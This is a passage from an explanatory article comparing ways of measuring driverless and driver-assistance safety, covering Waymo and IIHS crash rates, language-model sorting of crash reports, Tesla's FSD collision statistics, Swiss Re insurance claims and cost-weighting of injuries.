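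The effect of the different periods is harder to isolate. The study ends in December 2024, while the hub runs to June 2026, and about four-fifths of the hub's Bay Area miles came after the study ended. Neither source shows how Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco changed over those later months. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes across all cities has stayed fairly steady, so the effect is probably small. The study's injury rate for human drivers was 1.40 in 2022, the year that supplies most of Waymo's benchmark data, and 1.28 over the three years to 2024. Using the 2022 rate would raise the study's reduction only from 76% to 78%.

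Chance could also account for some of the difference. The study's San Francisco results are based on 25 Waymo crashes, five of which had known injuries. Allowing for chance in Waymo's counts, the 35% reduction has a confidence interval of about 4% to 58%, and the 76% reduction in injury crashes has one of about 43% to 92%. The hub's 90% falls within the interval for injury crashes, so the two sources' injury results may be consistent.

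### Sorting the reports with a language model

Teoh and colleagues say that reading every report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. They judged 736 crashes from three and a half years, while NHTSA now expects operators to report about 5,400 crashes of automated vehicles a year. They want the federal data to identify duplicate reports, use the KABCO scale for injuries and include mileage. In IIHS's summary, its president, David Harkey, said the results show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

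For *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which compares crash types without mileage data, Doyeon Jang used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read the crash descriptions. Removing duplicates and ineligible cases left 2,450 crashes from 2021 to 2026. Only the 828 from 2021 to 2024 could be compared with human drivers' crashes, because the national sample of police-reported crashes ends in 2024.

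Jang sorted the crashes in two ways. The first was a fixed rule that kept any crash with an injury of grade B or worse, a tow or a deployed airbag. For the second, Jang asked the model the IIHS question of whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. The model had to answer "no" unless the description gave a reason to answer "yes", such as an injury, a visit from the police or a crumpled panel. A broken sensor did not count as a reason. Jang accepted a difference between automated and human driving only if it appeared under both methods.

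The model labeled 27% of crashes "yes" or "maybe", while the IIHS researchers gave those labels to 22% of roughly the same set. Jang also tested the model by editing the crash descriptions. When an edit added a good reason to call the police, the model's output shifted toward "yes" in at least 94% of cases. But irrelevant edits, such as changing the operator's name, also changed the output about 18% of the time.

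Omissions in the operators' descriptions also caused errors. The federal form recorded an airbag deployment in 112 crashes, but the model classified 20 of them as not worth reporting because the operators' descriptions didn't mention the airbag. The IIHS researchers avoided this problem by checking the form as well as the description.

Operators also write the descriptions, and their wording can affect which vehicle appears to have hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to study rear-end crashes. Automated cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended, while human drivers did the hitting and were hit equally often. The IIHS researchers, who worked from the descriptions, found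 a similar ratio of 2 to 13 for Waymo.

### Tows without much damage

Jang's fixed rule initially made two types of crash seem too common among driverless cars. Backing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share.

Both results came from tows: in the 2,450 crashes, tow trucks took away only the automated car in 791 cases and the other vehicle in 159. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because usually the other vehicle hits the automated car while it is standing still. Operators send a tow truck whenever a car can't continue driving itself, for example because a bump has knocked a sensor out of alignment.

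When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained in the group, because all of them had qualified only through a tow of the automated car. The share of same-direction sideswipes fell from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it. Across the whole data set, the change cut the number of crashes that met the rule from 1,052 to 384.

This correction probably goes too far, since it also ignores tows of automated cars with broken axles or crushed doors. The two counts are best treated as upper and lower limits. A company that classed every tow-away crash as serious would make a driverless fleet look much worse than human drivers whose crashes caused the same damage. In every version of the sorting, driverless cars had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and relatively few crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path.

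### Crashes with an empty car

A crash is less likely to hurt anyone if one of the cars is empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, close to the 48% (31 of 64) that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo.

| Crashes | Share with an injury |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 65.6% |
| Driverless, all | 28.1% |
| Driverless, with passengers | 43.8% |
| Driverless, empty | 13.8% |

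The gap between human drivers and all driverless cars is 37.5 percentage points. Excluding empty cars narrows it to 21.8 points, so they account for about 42% of the gap. This comparison is also imperfect, because cars carrying passengers may take different routes at different times from cars returning to a depot.

The 42% applies only to the share of crashes that injure someone. It does not mean that empty cars account for 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes per mile, because that reduction also reflects how rarely its cars crash.

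Waymo accepts that empty cars partly explain its low injury rate, but considers them unlikely to explain most of it, since it also counts injuries to people outside the car and has a similar reduction in airbag crashes. Both reductions are 82%, but this is partly a coincidence, because the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% without the correction for underreporting. The airbag result is still good evidence that Waymo has fewer hard crashes, regardless of who is in the car.

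The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of how much the empty cars lower Waymo's injury count. Of the 33 Waymo crashes with passengers in the car, 15 caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 6 of the 31 with an empty car. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, the total would rise from 21 to about 29. Waymo's reduction, counting unknown injuries on both sides, would then fall from 75% to 66%. The same adjustment to the hub's 183 injury crashes would lower its reduction from 82% to about 75%, or to 72% using Jang's shares.

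The adjusted figures are more relevant to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver. Having fewer people in the path of a crash benefits everyone on the road, although Teoh and colleagues note that this benefit could shrink or disappear if robotaxis add to traffic.

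## Tesla's "major" and "minor" collisions

Tesla's safety figures are for supervised driver assistance, not driverless cars, so they reflect the driver as well as the software.

In July, *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese news item from IT之家, reported that Teslas in America drove 5.5 million miles per major collision with FSD and 2.2 million when people drove them with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. For minor collisions, the distances were 1.6 million and 717,000 miles. By November, Tesla was promoting FSD as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from the newsletter Motorhead. The factor of nine comes from a comparison with all American traffic, and it falls to 2.5 when FSD is compared with manually driven Teslas.

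### What the car records

Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence that the company prepared for European regulators, defines both terms. In a major collision, an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys in the Tesla. In a minor collision, nothing deploys, but the impact changes the Tesla's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Regardless of who was at fault, Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment.

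The sensors measure only what happens to the Tesla. If a two-tonne car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 30 mph, the impact slows the car by only about 1 mph. Unless a restraint deployed, the crash would count as neither major nor minor, even if the pedestrian died. Waymo's main airbag measure also includes airbags in other vehicles.

### A benchmark built from tow-away crashes

For the national benchmark, Tesla uses the Crash Investigation Sampling System, the federal sample of tow-away crashes. Tesla divides the miles that all American vehicles drive by the estimated number of vehicles in such crashes. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports about 3.3 trillion miles and nearly 5 million major collisions, or one collision per 660,000 miles.

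Tesla counts a crash as a major collision only if a restraint deployed in the Tesla, while the benchmark includes every vehicle in a tow-away crash, whether or not its airbags deployed. If one car hit another from behind at a red light, and the car in front was towed but no airbag deployed, the benchmark would include both cars. Tesla would record no major collision, even if both cars were Teslas.

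The size of the error depends on how many of the vehicles in the benchmark had an airbag deployment of their own. Multiplying Tesla's advantage by that share corrects for the mismatch. With FSD at 5.5 million miles per major collision, different assumptions give:

| Assumed share of benchmark vehicles with a deployed airbag | Miles per airbag deployment, all traffic | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|
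| 100% (Tesla's comparison) | 660,000 | 8.3 times |
| 50% | 1.3 million | 4.2 times |
| 33% | 2.0 million | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 2.6 million | 2.1 times |

Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that a Reuters investigation in May 2026 found Tesla's statistics were inflated by a factor of three. The 33% row is consistent with that finding if this mismatch caused all of the inflation.

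Waymo's human benchmark provides a rough check on Tesla's. On the city streets where Waymo drives, human drivers have a crash that deploys an airbag in their own vehicle 1.06 times per million miles. Tesla's November 2025 benchmark for non-highway roads was one major collision per 505,000 miles, or 1.98 per million. That is about 1.9 times Waymo's figure, even though Waymo's streets probably have more crashes per mile than most, so Tesla's benchmark looks too high by at least that factor.

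Tesla acknowledges that its method has limitations, including underreporting. But even if police records lacked 32% of these crashes, correcting for this would raise the 2.8 in the table only to about 4.1. The missing share is probably smaller than 32% for crashes that need a tow truck.

Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argue in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag deployments, which may have been a better match.

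The benchmark for minor collisions has even less to do with ordinary traffic, because Tesla infers it from its own cars. Manually driven Teslas have about three minor collisions for every major one, so Tesla assumes that all American vehicles do too, and multiplies the national major rate by that ratio. Fortune (2026) gives the result as one minor collision per 229,000 miles. The calculation amounts to:

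FSD's advantage in minor collisions = (national major rate / manual Tesla major rate) × (manual Tesla minor rate / FSD minor rate)

With the 2026 figures, that is 3.3 × 2.2, or about 7.4. The 3.3 comes entirely from the comparison between tow-away crashes and airbag deployments, so any error in the major benchmark changes the minor figure by the same factor. If the major benchmark is three times too high, the advantage in minor collisions falls to about 2.5. The minor figure therefore isn't independent evidence for the major one.

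### Why Tesla gives no injury or death rates

Tesla regards the tow-away sample as closest in severity to its own major collisions, and likes that it can include crashes in which nobody was injured. It rejected the general federal sample of police-reported crashes because about 72% of those crashes in 2023 involved only property damage, and most of them may not have triggered airbags or other restraints. It also rejected the federal census of fatal crashes because the census covers only a fraction of the most severe deployments and includes some crashes that a car's sensors have difficulty detecting.

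These are reasonable grounds for not comparing airbag crashes with fatal ones, but they don't explain why Tesla publishes no death rate. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) reports Tesla's explanation that its cars' automatic reports don't record whether anyone was hurt or killed. Koopman accepts that an airbag sensor can't detect this, but points out that Tesla must report injuries and deaths to NHTSA anyway. Tesla could also draw a sample from its own insurance business.

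A death rate for FSD would not depend on what counts as a "major" collision, and Tesla, unlike Waymo, has the mileage to measure that rate. By early 2026, its customers had driven 8.2 billion miles with FSD and were adding more than 20 million a day. At that pace, about a month later they would have passed the 8.8 billion miles that RAND calculated are needed to measure a death rate to within 20%. By the summer, they would have passed the 11 billion needed to prove a 20% reduction.

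Koopman also objects that Tesla's data may omit the most violent crashes, because they can destroy the equipment the car uses to send reports. He knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Missing reports like these would barely change the collision rate. In the first ten months of 2025, North American drivers covered 1.9 billion miles with FSD in the newer Teslas that *Article 39* analyses, and had 382 major collisions. Over the same distance, ordinary American traffic would have about 21 deaths. If FSD's death rate were the same and Tesla had received no data from any of the fatal crashes, the count of major collisions would be only about 5% too low, but a count of deaths based on these reports would be zero.

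### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars the "most direct and statistically valid" one. It avoids the problem with tow-away crashes because the same sensors record collisions in both groups by the same definition. It also avoids Koopman's objection that the national average includes many cars more than 12 years old, which lack the safety features of a new Tesla.

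But Tesla has changed its categories before. In *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, Goodall (2023) studied the company's quarterly reports on Autopilot, its older assistance system. The reports originally divided miles driven without Autopilot into those with active safety features and those without. In January 2023, Tesla merged the two categories and revised its past figures, saying it had found duplicate crashes, invalid mileage records and crashes in which no restraint had deployed.

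The revisions lowered Autopilot's crash rate by up to 11% in some quarters and raised it by up to 13% in others. Merging the categories had a larger effect. In the second quarter of 2020, Autopilot originally had 22.1 crashes per 100 million miles, half the rate of 44.1 for manual driving with active safety features. The revision lowered Autopilot's rate to 19.7 and raised the manual rate to 61.3, which made Autopilot's rate 68% lower than the manual rate.

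Goodall calculated that driving without active safety features must have made up about 86% of the merged category that quarter. He found this surprising because automatic emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive. He could not determine how Tesla had sorted the miles. The current reports separate the two groups again, and define cars without active safety features as early cars that never had them. Those cars drove only 0.6% of the manual miles in North America in 2025, so "without active safety features" almost certainly meant something different in 2020.

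*Article 39* is much more detailed than those early reports. It gives collision counts and miles driven for each type of road from January to October 2025. The FSD group includes only cars with Hardware 4, the newer onboard computer. The table shows major collisions per million miles for both groups in North America.

| Road | Major collisions with FSD | FSD | Manual, with active safety | Reduction (confidence interval) |
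|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% (34–54%) |
| Arterial roads | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% (55–78%) |
| Urban collector roads | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% (41–57%) |
| Local streets | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% (21–55%) |

Minor collisions were 48 to 59% less common with FSD, depending on the road.

Road type affects the comparison because drivers use FSD more on highways, where collisions are rarer. Highways made up 63% of FSD miles but 46% of manual miles. With all roads pooled, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving. If manual drivers had driven the same mix of roads as FSD, they would have had about 752 major collisions. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer. The headline figures of 5.5 and 2.2 million miles aren't adjusted for road type, so part of the 2.5-fold difference between them probably comes from the mix of roads.

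Motorhead reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. If FSD's rate of major collisions on each type of road had stayed at its 2025 level, that change alone would have raised the overall rate by about 7%.

### Objections that still apply

Koopman's objection about easy miles is the most serious one for the comparison within the fleet. Drivers choose when to use FSD, and he cites reports that it turns itself off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Tesla admits that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and describes the results as associations, not proof of cause. Fatal crash rates are about six times as high on weekend nights as on weekdays, so differences in when people use FSD could account for a good part of a 49% reduction.

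The drivers and cars also differ. People who pay for FSD may be older or live in places with better roads. The FSD group includes only cars with the newer computer, while the manual group includes every Tesla with active safety features, including some cars that are many years old.

One study in *Article 39* avoids part of this problem because it includes only cars with Hardware 4 whose owners had enabled FSD. During highway lane changes in October and November 2025, these cars had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD, and 528 in 106 million without it. The rate was 99% lower with FSD, a much larger reduction than the 52% for minor collisions on highways overall. This might be because FSD is exceptionally good at changing lanes, or because drivers do the awkward lane changes themselves.

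Koopman also thinks that five seconds is too short. A driver may take longer to recover from a situation that FSD created, and the federal crash reports use 30 seconds. Tesla counts a crash outside its window as manual, which improves FSD's rate and slightly worsens the manual rate. The 49% reduction would disappear only if about 350 major collisions were in the wrong group, nearly as many as the 382 that Tesla attributed to FSD. That seems unlikely, especially because a 30-second window would also include crashes that had nothing to do with FSD.

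The federal reports also allow a rough check of Tesla's figure. Motorhead counted 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which a Tesla was using driver assistance and an airbag deployed. If customers drove 20 million miles a day with FSD in that period, that is about one crash per 5.7 million miles, close to Tesla's figure despite the longer window. The comparison is imprecise because the federal count can include Autopilot and the mileage includes other countries. Koopman also notes that NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's crash reporting.

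Lost data matters less in comparisons within the Tesla fleet because it affects both groups, unless crashes with FSD are more often violent enough to destroy the equipment. The lack of death figures matters just as much as before. Koopman concludes that FSD might be either safer or more dangerous than manual driving in the same conditions. Tesla has not proved otherwise, but the results by road type, which his 2025 critique did not address, make a large increase in airbag crashes look unlikely.

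### The evidence for European approval

Tesla wrote *Article 39* to win exemptions from European rules on driver assistance. *Article 39* gives results by road type, which partly answers Koopman's complaint about how Tesla classified highways, and it includes collision counts, so outsiders can redo the arithmetic. Tesla also says that it spent several months checking the data with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, including whether Tesla had assigned collisions to the right group. That partly provides the independent review that Koopman found missing.

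The public still can't see much of the evidence. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch approval file is sealed. Tesla also redacted the reasons two of its cars were stopped in live traffic lanes, with driver assistance engaged, when the fatal crashes happened. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Reuters review found Tesla had shown Swedish and Dutch regulators self-published figures that researchers consider misleading.

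Roads are safer in Europe, so European drivers are a harder benchmark. Compared with manually driven Teslas there, FSD in North America had 43% fewer major collisions on arterial roads and 16% fewer on urban collectors. There was no significant difference on local streets or highways. Applying the European rates to FSD's mix of roads gives a reduction in major collisions of about 12%, compared with 49% against North American drivers. Neither figure measures how FSD would perform on European roads.

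Tesla's staff drove about a million miles with FSD in Europe without a collision that the company attributed to the system. European Tesla drivers would average about 0.3 major and 0.9 minor collisions over that distance, so this record is weak evidence of the system's safety. Tesla's staff also drove nearly two million miles manually without a collision.

Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities and sorted some results by weather and time of day. Each test is one encounter with a feature such as a roundabout or crosswalk, and FSD fails if the safety driver has to intervene. It passed 99.7% of tests at crosswalks and 97.5% at traffic lights, so the driver intervened at about one light in 40. No test ended in what Tesla calls a safety-critical event. The tests only partly address the objection about conditions, because Tesla gives no results for human drivers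 on the same routes. They also show how much a collision rate for supervised driving can depend on the supervisor.

Tesla also reports indirect measures of safety, such as how often automatic emergency braking activates. In North America, it activated 73 to 84% less often with FSD, while major collisions fell by 40 to 69%. Emergency braking is therefore a poor substitute for collisions, at least for judging the size of an improvement. On local streets in Europe, emergency braking activated about as often with FSD as without.

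The first results from European customers cover five countries from April to July 2026. On highways, FSD had no major collisions in 41.9 million kilometres, and Tesla called this 8.5 times safer than manual driving. The vendor EVANNEX (2026) gives the manual record as 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometres, a rate that would produce about 8.6 collisions over FSD's distance. Tesla seems to have assumed one FSD collision, because no ratio can be calculated from zero. The confidence interval implies a reduction of at least 57%. On other roads, FSD had 6 collisions in 23.8 million kilometres, against about 17 expected. This is a 64% reduction, with a confidence interval from about 22% to 87%.

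The manual rates behind these ratios work out at 0.33 collisions per million miles on highways and about 1.1 on other roads, nearly three times the European rates for major collisions in *Article 39* (0.12 and 0.42). The five countries may differ from the rest of Europe, or the manual count may include some minor collisions. If it does include them, FSD's advantage could be much smaller, because FSD's rate on non-highway roads was 0.41, almost the same as the earlier manual rate of 0.42.

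Tesla's overall European figure, 5.2 times safer, also seems to be raised by FSD's larger share of highway driving. Weighting the manual rates by FSD's mix of roads gives a ratio of about 4.2. EVwire reports that Tesla's own ratio later fell to 4.1, after 102 million kilometres.

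## Swiss Re's insurance claims and the use of money to weigh crashes

Waymo and Tesla both count crashes above some level of severity. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, or company that insures other insurers, has worked with Waymo to measure how often people claim compensation after a crash, which requires no such cutoff. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for damaged property and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers would have had.

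### What a liability claim measures

A third-party liability claim is a request for money from someone who may be responsible for another person's injury or damaged property. Insurers record bodily-injury and property-damage claims separately, so one crash can lead to both. In the earlier example, the driver who was hit at a red light could claim from the other driver for her bent wheel and sore neck, while he would have no reason to claim from her. His insurer would record two claims, and nobody would have to decide whether her injury was serious.

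The measure leaves out any harm for which nobody seeks payment from the insured party. A driver who falls asleep, hits a tree and breaks his back has no one else to claim from, so his injury doesn't count. A scrape that two drivers settle in cash doesn't count either, and neither does a hit-and-run if nobody identifies the driver. Uninsured drivers are missing from the human benchmark. If they crash more than other people, the benchmark makes human drivers look safer than they are.

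Leaving out injuries to drivers who cause their own crashes is useful here because it reduces the benefit a robotaxi gets from having no driver to hurt. Empty passenger seats can still reduce claims, because injured passengers can claim.

People may also be quicker to claim against a large company than against a neighbour, although Waymo's cameras probably help it rebut weak claims. An insurer may pay a small, doubtful claim because contesting it would cost more. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and a co-author of the research, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric" because insurers pay for many reasons other than responsibility, but she considers them a very good metric.

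### The studies at 3.8 million and 25.3 million miles

In the first study, *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023) compared Waymo's claims per mile with Swiss Re's data on privately owned cars in the same zip codes. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had no bodily-injury claims, compared with 1.11 per million miles for human drivers. It had 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. Claims were also significantly less frequent over 35 million miles of testing with a specialist at the wheel, but those miles reflect the specialist's driving as well as the software's.

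The second study covered 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to Waymo (2024), its human benchmark is based on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo claims. The confidence intervals below therefore account only for chance variation in those claims.

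| Miles | Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | Property damage | 3 | 12 | 76% (29–95%) |
| 3.8 million | Bodily injury | 0 | 4 | 100% (13–100%) |
| 25.3 million | Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% (78–95%) |
| 25.3 million | Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% (72–99%) |

The second study is far more convincing than the first, although it had two injury claims and a smaller reduction. The first study's record of no injury claims was much weaker evidence than it sounds.

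The second study also compared Waymo with newer cars that have modern driver-assistance features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these cars. The rounded percentages imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. Waymo's advantage hardly shrinks against newer cars, which partly answers the objection that robotaxis look safe because they are new.

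The mileage of human drivers is less certain than their number of claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* points out that the first study relied on estimates of how far insured people drive each year, which may be inaccurate. If they drove 20% farther than estimated, the first study's reduction in property claims would fall from 76% to 71%. They would have to have driven almost nine times as far as estimated to account for the second study's entire 88% reduction. Matching by zip code is also rougher than matching by the map cells that Waymo uses for its crash benchmarks, because a car insured in San Francisco may do much of its driving elsewhere.

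Outsiders can't easily repeat the study for other fleets because it needs both an operator's mileage and its claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that the mileage requirement by itself limits such studies to operators that publish their mileage.

### Claims that arrive late

A crash enters a police database within days or weeks, but a claim can take much longer. In California and Arizona, people generally have two years to sue over an injury, and some wait to see whether they recover. This delay especially affects a growing fleet because so many of its miles are recent. Both of Waymo's injury claims in the second study were still open when it was published.

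Insurers estimate late claims from how older claims developed. If 80% of claims usually arrive within a year, insurers divide the one-year count by 0.8. Di Lillo and colleagues say they followed the industry's practice for predicting how claims will develop, but past patterns for private cars may not fit a robotaxi company. If half of Waymo's eventual injury claims had been missing, the true count would have been four instead of two, and the reduction 85% instead of 92%. Late claims could therefore change the percentage noticeably without overturning the result.

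### Responsibility and involvement

Claim counts can differ from Waymo's own crash counts, which include crashes regardless of fault. At the rates on Waymo's safety page, its cars would have about 17 injury crashes in 25.3 million miles, but they had two injury claims, or about one for every eight crashes. Human drivers would have about 95 injury crashes and 26 claims over the same distance, or more than one claim for every four crashes. Two claims are too few to measure Waymo's ratio well, but one would expect a lower ratio if other drivers cause most of its crashes.

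Claims are the better measure of how much harm a fleet is responsible for, but they can miss harm that it provokes. If a robotaxi often braked hard for no good reason, the drivers who hit it from behind would usually have to pay. Its claims record could remain excellent while more people were hurt around it, and only a count that ignores fault would reveal the problem.

A count of claims also gives every injury the same weight. A death and a sore neck can each produce one bodily-injury claim, so the 92% reduction doesn't show how severe the injuries in the remaining claims were.

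### From claims to the cost of harm

Insurers usually pay more for worse injuries, so the amount paid may reflect severity better than the number of claims does. But payments also depend on lawyers, juries and policy limits. *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports an underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi losses in American courts. (A "nuclear verdict" is an exceptionally large jury award.) According to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), the insurers' association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before insurers price automated miles differently.

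Payments can also fall well short of the harm. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that private insurers cover 54% of the economic cost of American crashes and that victims pay 23% themselves. Economists therefore estimate the cost of the harm directly, whoever pays for it. They give each level of injury a value and add up the results:

total cost = sum over all severity levels of (number of people × value per person)

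The values from Blincoe and colleagues, in 2019 dollars, are:

| Severity | Economic cost | Lost quality of life | Total per person | Number equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS 1 (minor) | $19,344 | $41,112 | $60,456 | 186 |
| MAIS 2 (moderate) | $71,419 | $402,341 | $473,760 | 24 |
| MAIS 3 (serious) | $280,726 | $1,763,881 | $2,044,607 | 5.5 |
| MAIS 4 (severe) | $675,727 | $2,938,008 | $3,613,735 | 3.1 |
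| MAIS 5 (critical) | $979,328 | $5,068,923 | $6,048,251 | 1.9 |
| Death | $1,606,644 | $9,651,851 | $11,258,495 | 1 |

The economic cost includes medical care, lost work, legal fees, property damage and traffic delays. It would be a poor measure of harm by itself. Medical care for someone who dies costs $17,289 on average, a quarter of the cost for a survivor with a MAIS 3 injury, because people who die often need little treatment.

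The larger part, lost quality of life, is calculated from the value of a statistical life. Researchers infer this value from what people pay for safety products or the extra wages they accept for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the Department of Transportation updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million as the current federal value for analyses in 2025 dollars. The value for 2019 was $10.9 million.

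Nonfatal injuries receive a fraction of this value, and federal sources give different fractions. FMCSA, the agency that regulates trucks and buses, uses 0.003 for MAIS 1, 0.105 for MAIS 3 and 0.593 for MAIS 5 in its *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026). Blincoe and colleagues developed new factors for their study, and they put the quality-of-life loss from a MAIS 3 injury at 18% of the loss from a death, compared with 10.5% in FMCSA's method.

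To value the injuries in police records, analysts first have to translate the letter grades into MAIS scores. Based on the medical scores in the linked 2017 records, the average value for people whom Wisconsin police graded A is about $955,000 each, if everyone with a MAIS of 3 or more is counted at the MAIS 3 value. The true average would be higher because some of them had injuries above MAIS 3. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* gives values for 2024 on a scale close to the police one: $14,393,000 for a death, $1,167,000 for a disabling injury, $253,000 for an evident injury and $138,000 for a possible one.

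Weighing crashes by cost makes underreporting less of a problem, because the crashes missing from police records are mostly mild. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that these crashes account for only 13% of the total harm. Costs also include nonfatal injuries, which a death count leaves out and which make up 61% of the harm, compared with 30% for deaths.

### Two fleets with the same mileage

Suppose that two fleets each drive 100 million miles. The city fleet hurts 150 people slightly (MAIS 1) and kills nobody. The freeway fleet hurts 30 people slightly and kills one. Leaving aside crashes without injuries, they compare as follows:

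| Measure | City fleet | Freeway fleet | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hurt or killed | 150 | 31 | Freeway |
| Deaths | 0 | 1 | City |
| Total cost, Blincoe and colleagues | $9.1 million | $13.1 million | City |
| Economic cost only | $2.9 million | $2.2 million | Freeway |
| Total cost, National Safety Council | $20.7 million | $18.5 million | Freeway |

Measured by injuries, the freeway fleet is almost five times as safe as the city fleet, but its one death makes up 86% of its total cost in the third row. That death raises the freeway fleet's cost from $1.8 million, a fifth of the city fleet's, to 44% more than the city fleet's. The city fleet would have to slightly injure another 66 people for the two totals to be equal.

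The Council's values reverse the ranking because they make a death worth about 104 possible injuries instead of 186 minor ones. Police grade some people as possibly injured who turn out to have worse injuries, which raises the average for that grade. The method avoids a threshold, but its result can still depend on whose values an analyst uses.

One death can also be bad luck. A fleet with the national death rate has a one-in-three chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, so chance alone could change its total cost by $11 million. An analyst can reduce this effect by giving every death and every injury of MAIS 3 or more the same average value, about $4 million based on figures from Blincoe and colleagues. The freeway fleet's cost then falls to $5.8 million, and the fleet again ranks as safer. The total becomes steadier, but it no longer distinguishes a death from a serious injury,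 and making that distinction was the reason for using money.

The calculation can be done roughly for Waymo's record through June 2026 by assuming that its two known fatal crashes are among its three serious ones and that each crash had one victim. At the Council's values, the two deaths, one serious injury and 180 milder injuries (all counted as "possible") cost about $55 million. At the human rates, with the fatal-crash rate weighted to Waymo's cities, the same distance would result in about 8 deaths, 50 serious injuries and 966 milder ones, costing $307 million. Waymo's total is 82% lower, though two deaths account for more than half of it. With seven deaths, near the top of the confidence interval for a count of two, it would still be 59% lower. Because a cost comparison includes injuries, it can favour Waymo before there is enough data to draw a conclusion from deaths alone.

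### Objections to putting a price on lives

Many people find it offensive to put a price on a life. The usual defence is that the value describes what people will pay to reduce small risks, not what anyone would accept in exchange for a particular person. This defence is correct but incomplete, because the death in the freeway fleet's record is a particular person's. Blincoe and colleagues themselves say that relieving suffering can be justified without any economic case.

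The dollar values are also uncertain. Published values of a statistical life range from a few million dollars to more than $30 million. The Department of Transportation recommends testing values 40% above and below its own, which puts the harm from American crashes in 2019 between $869 billion and $1.76 trillion. The values for injuries are averages, and an individual case can cost three or more times as much. They also depend on a scale that measures the threat to life, so a leg injury that disables someone for years may get a low score.

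Another objection is that 186 sore necks may not be as bad as one death, whatever the calculated totals. Better data would not settle this, because someone who holds this view will reject any total in which enough minor injuries can outweigh a life.

The reply is that a threshold also gives each injury a weight, without stating it. Taking a death as 1, the weights are:

| Measure | Minor injury (MAIS 1) | Serious injury (MAIS 3) | Death |
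|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MAIS 3 or worse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any injury | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost, Blincoe and colleagues | 0.005 | 0.18 | 1 |

An any-injury count gives a sore neck the same weight as a death, and a death count gives paralysis no weight. Hardly anyone would agree with either weighting. The money values are uncertain, but they are surely closer to what most people think. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Mortality Valuation In Policy Assessment* (2026), which draws on a meta-analysis of 277 studies, argues that policymakers too often weigh costs against lives without a consistent method.

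This reply is a good argument against using a single threshold, but not against refusing to add the levels together. An operator can publish deaths, serious injuries and minor injuries separately, and if one fleet does better on all three, nobody needs weights. A regulator does need them when it has to choose between fleets that each do better on a different measure, as the city and freeway fleets do.

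## Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler

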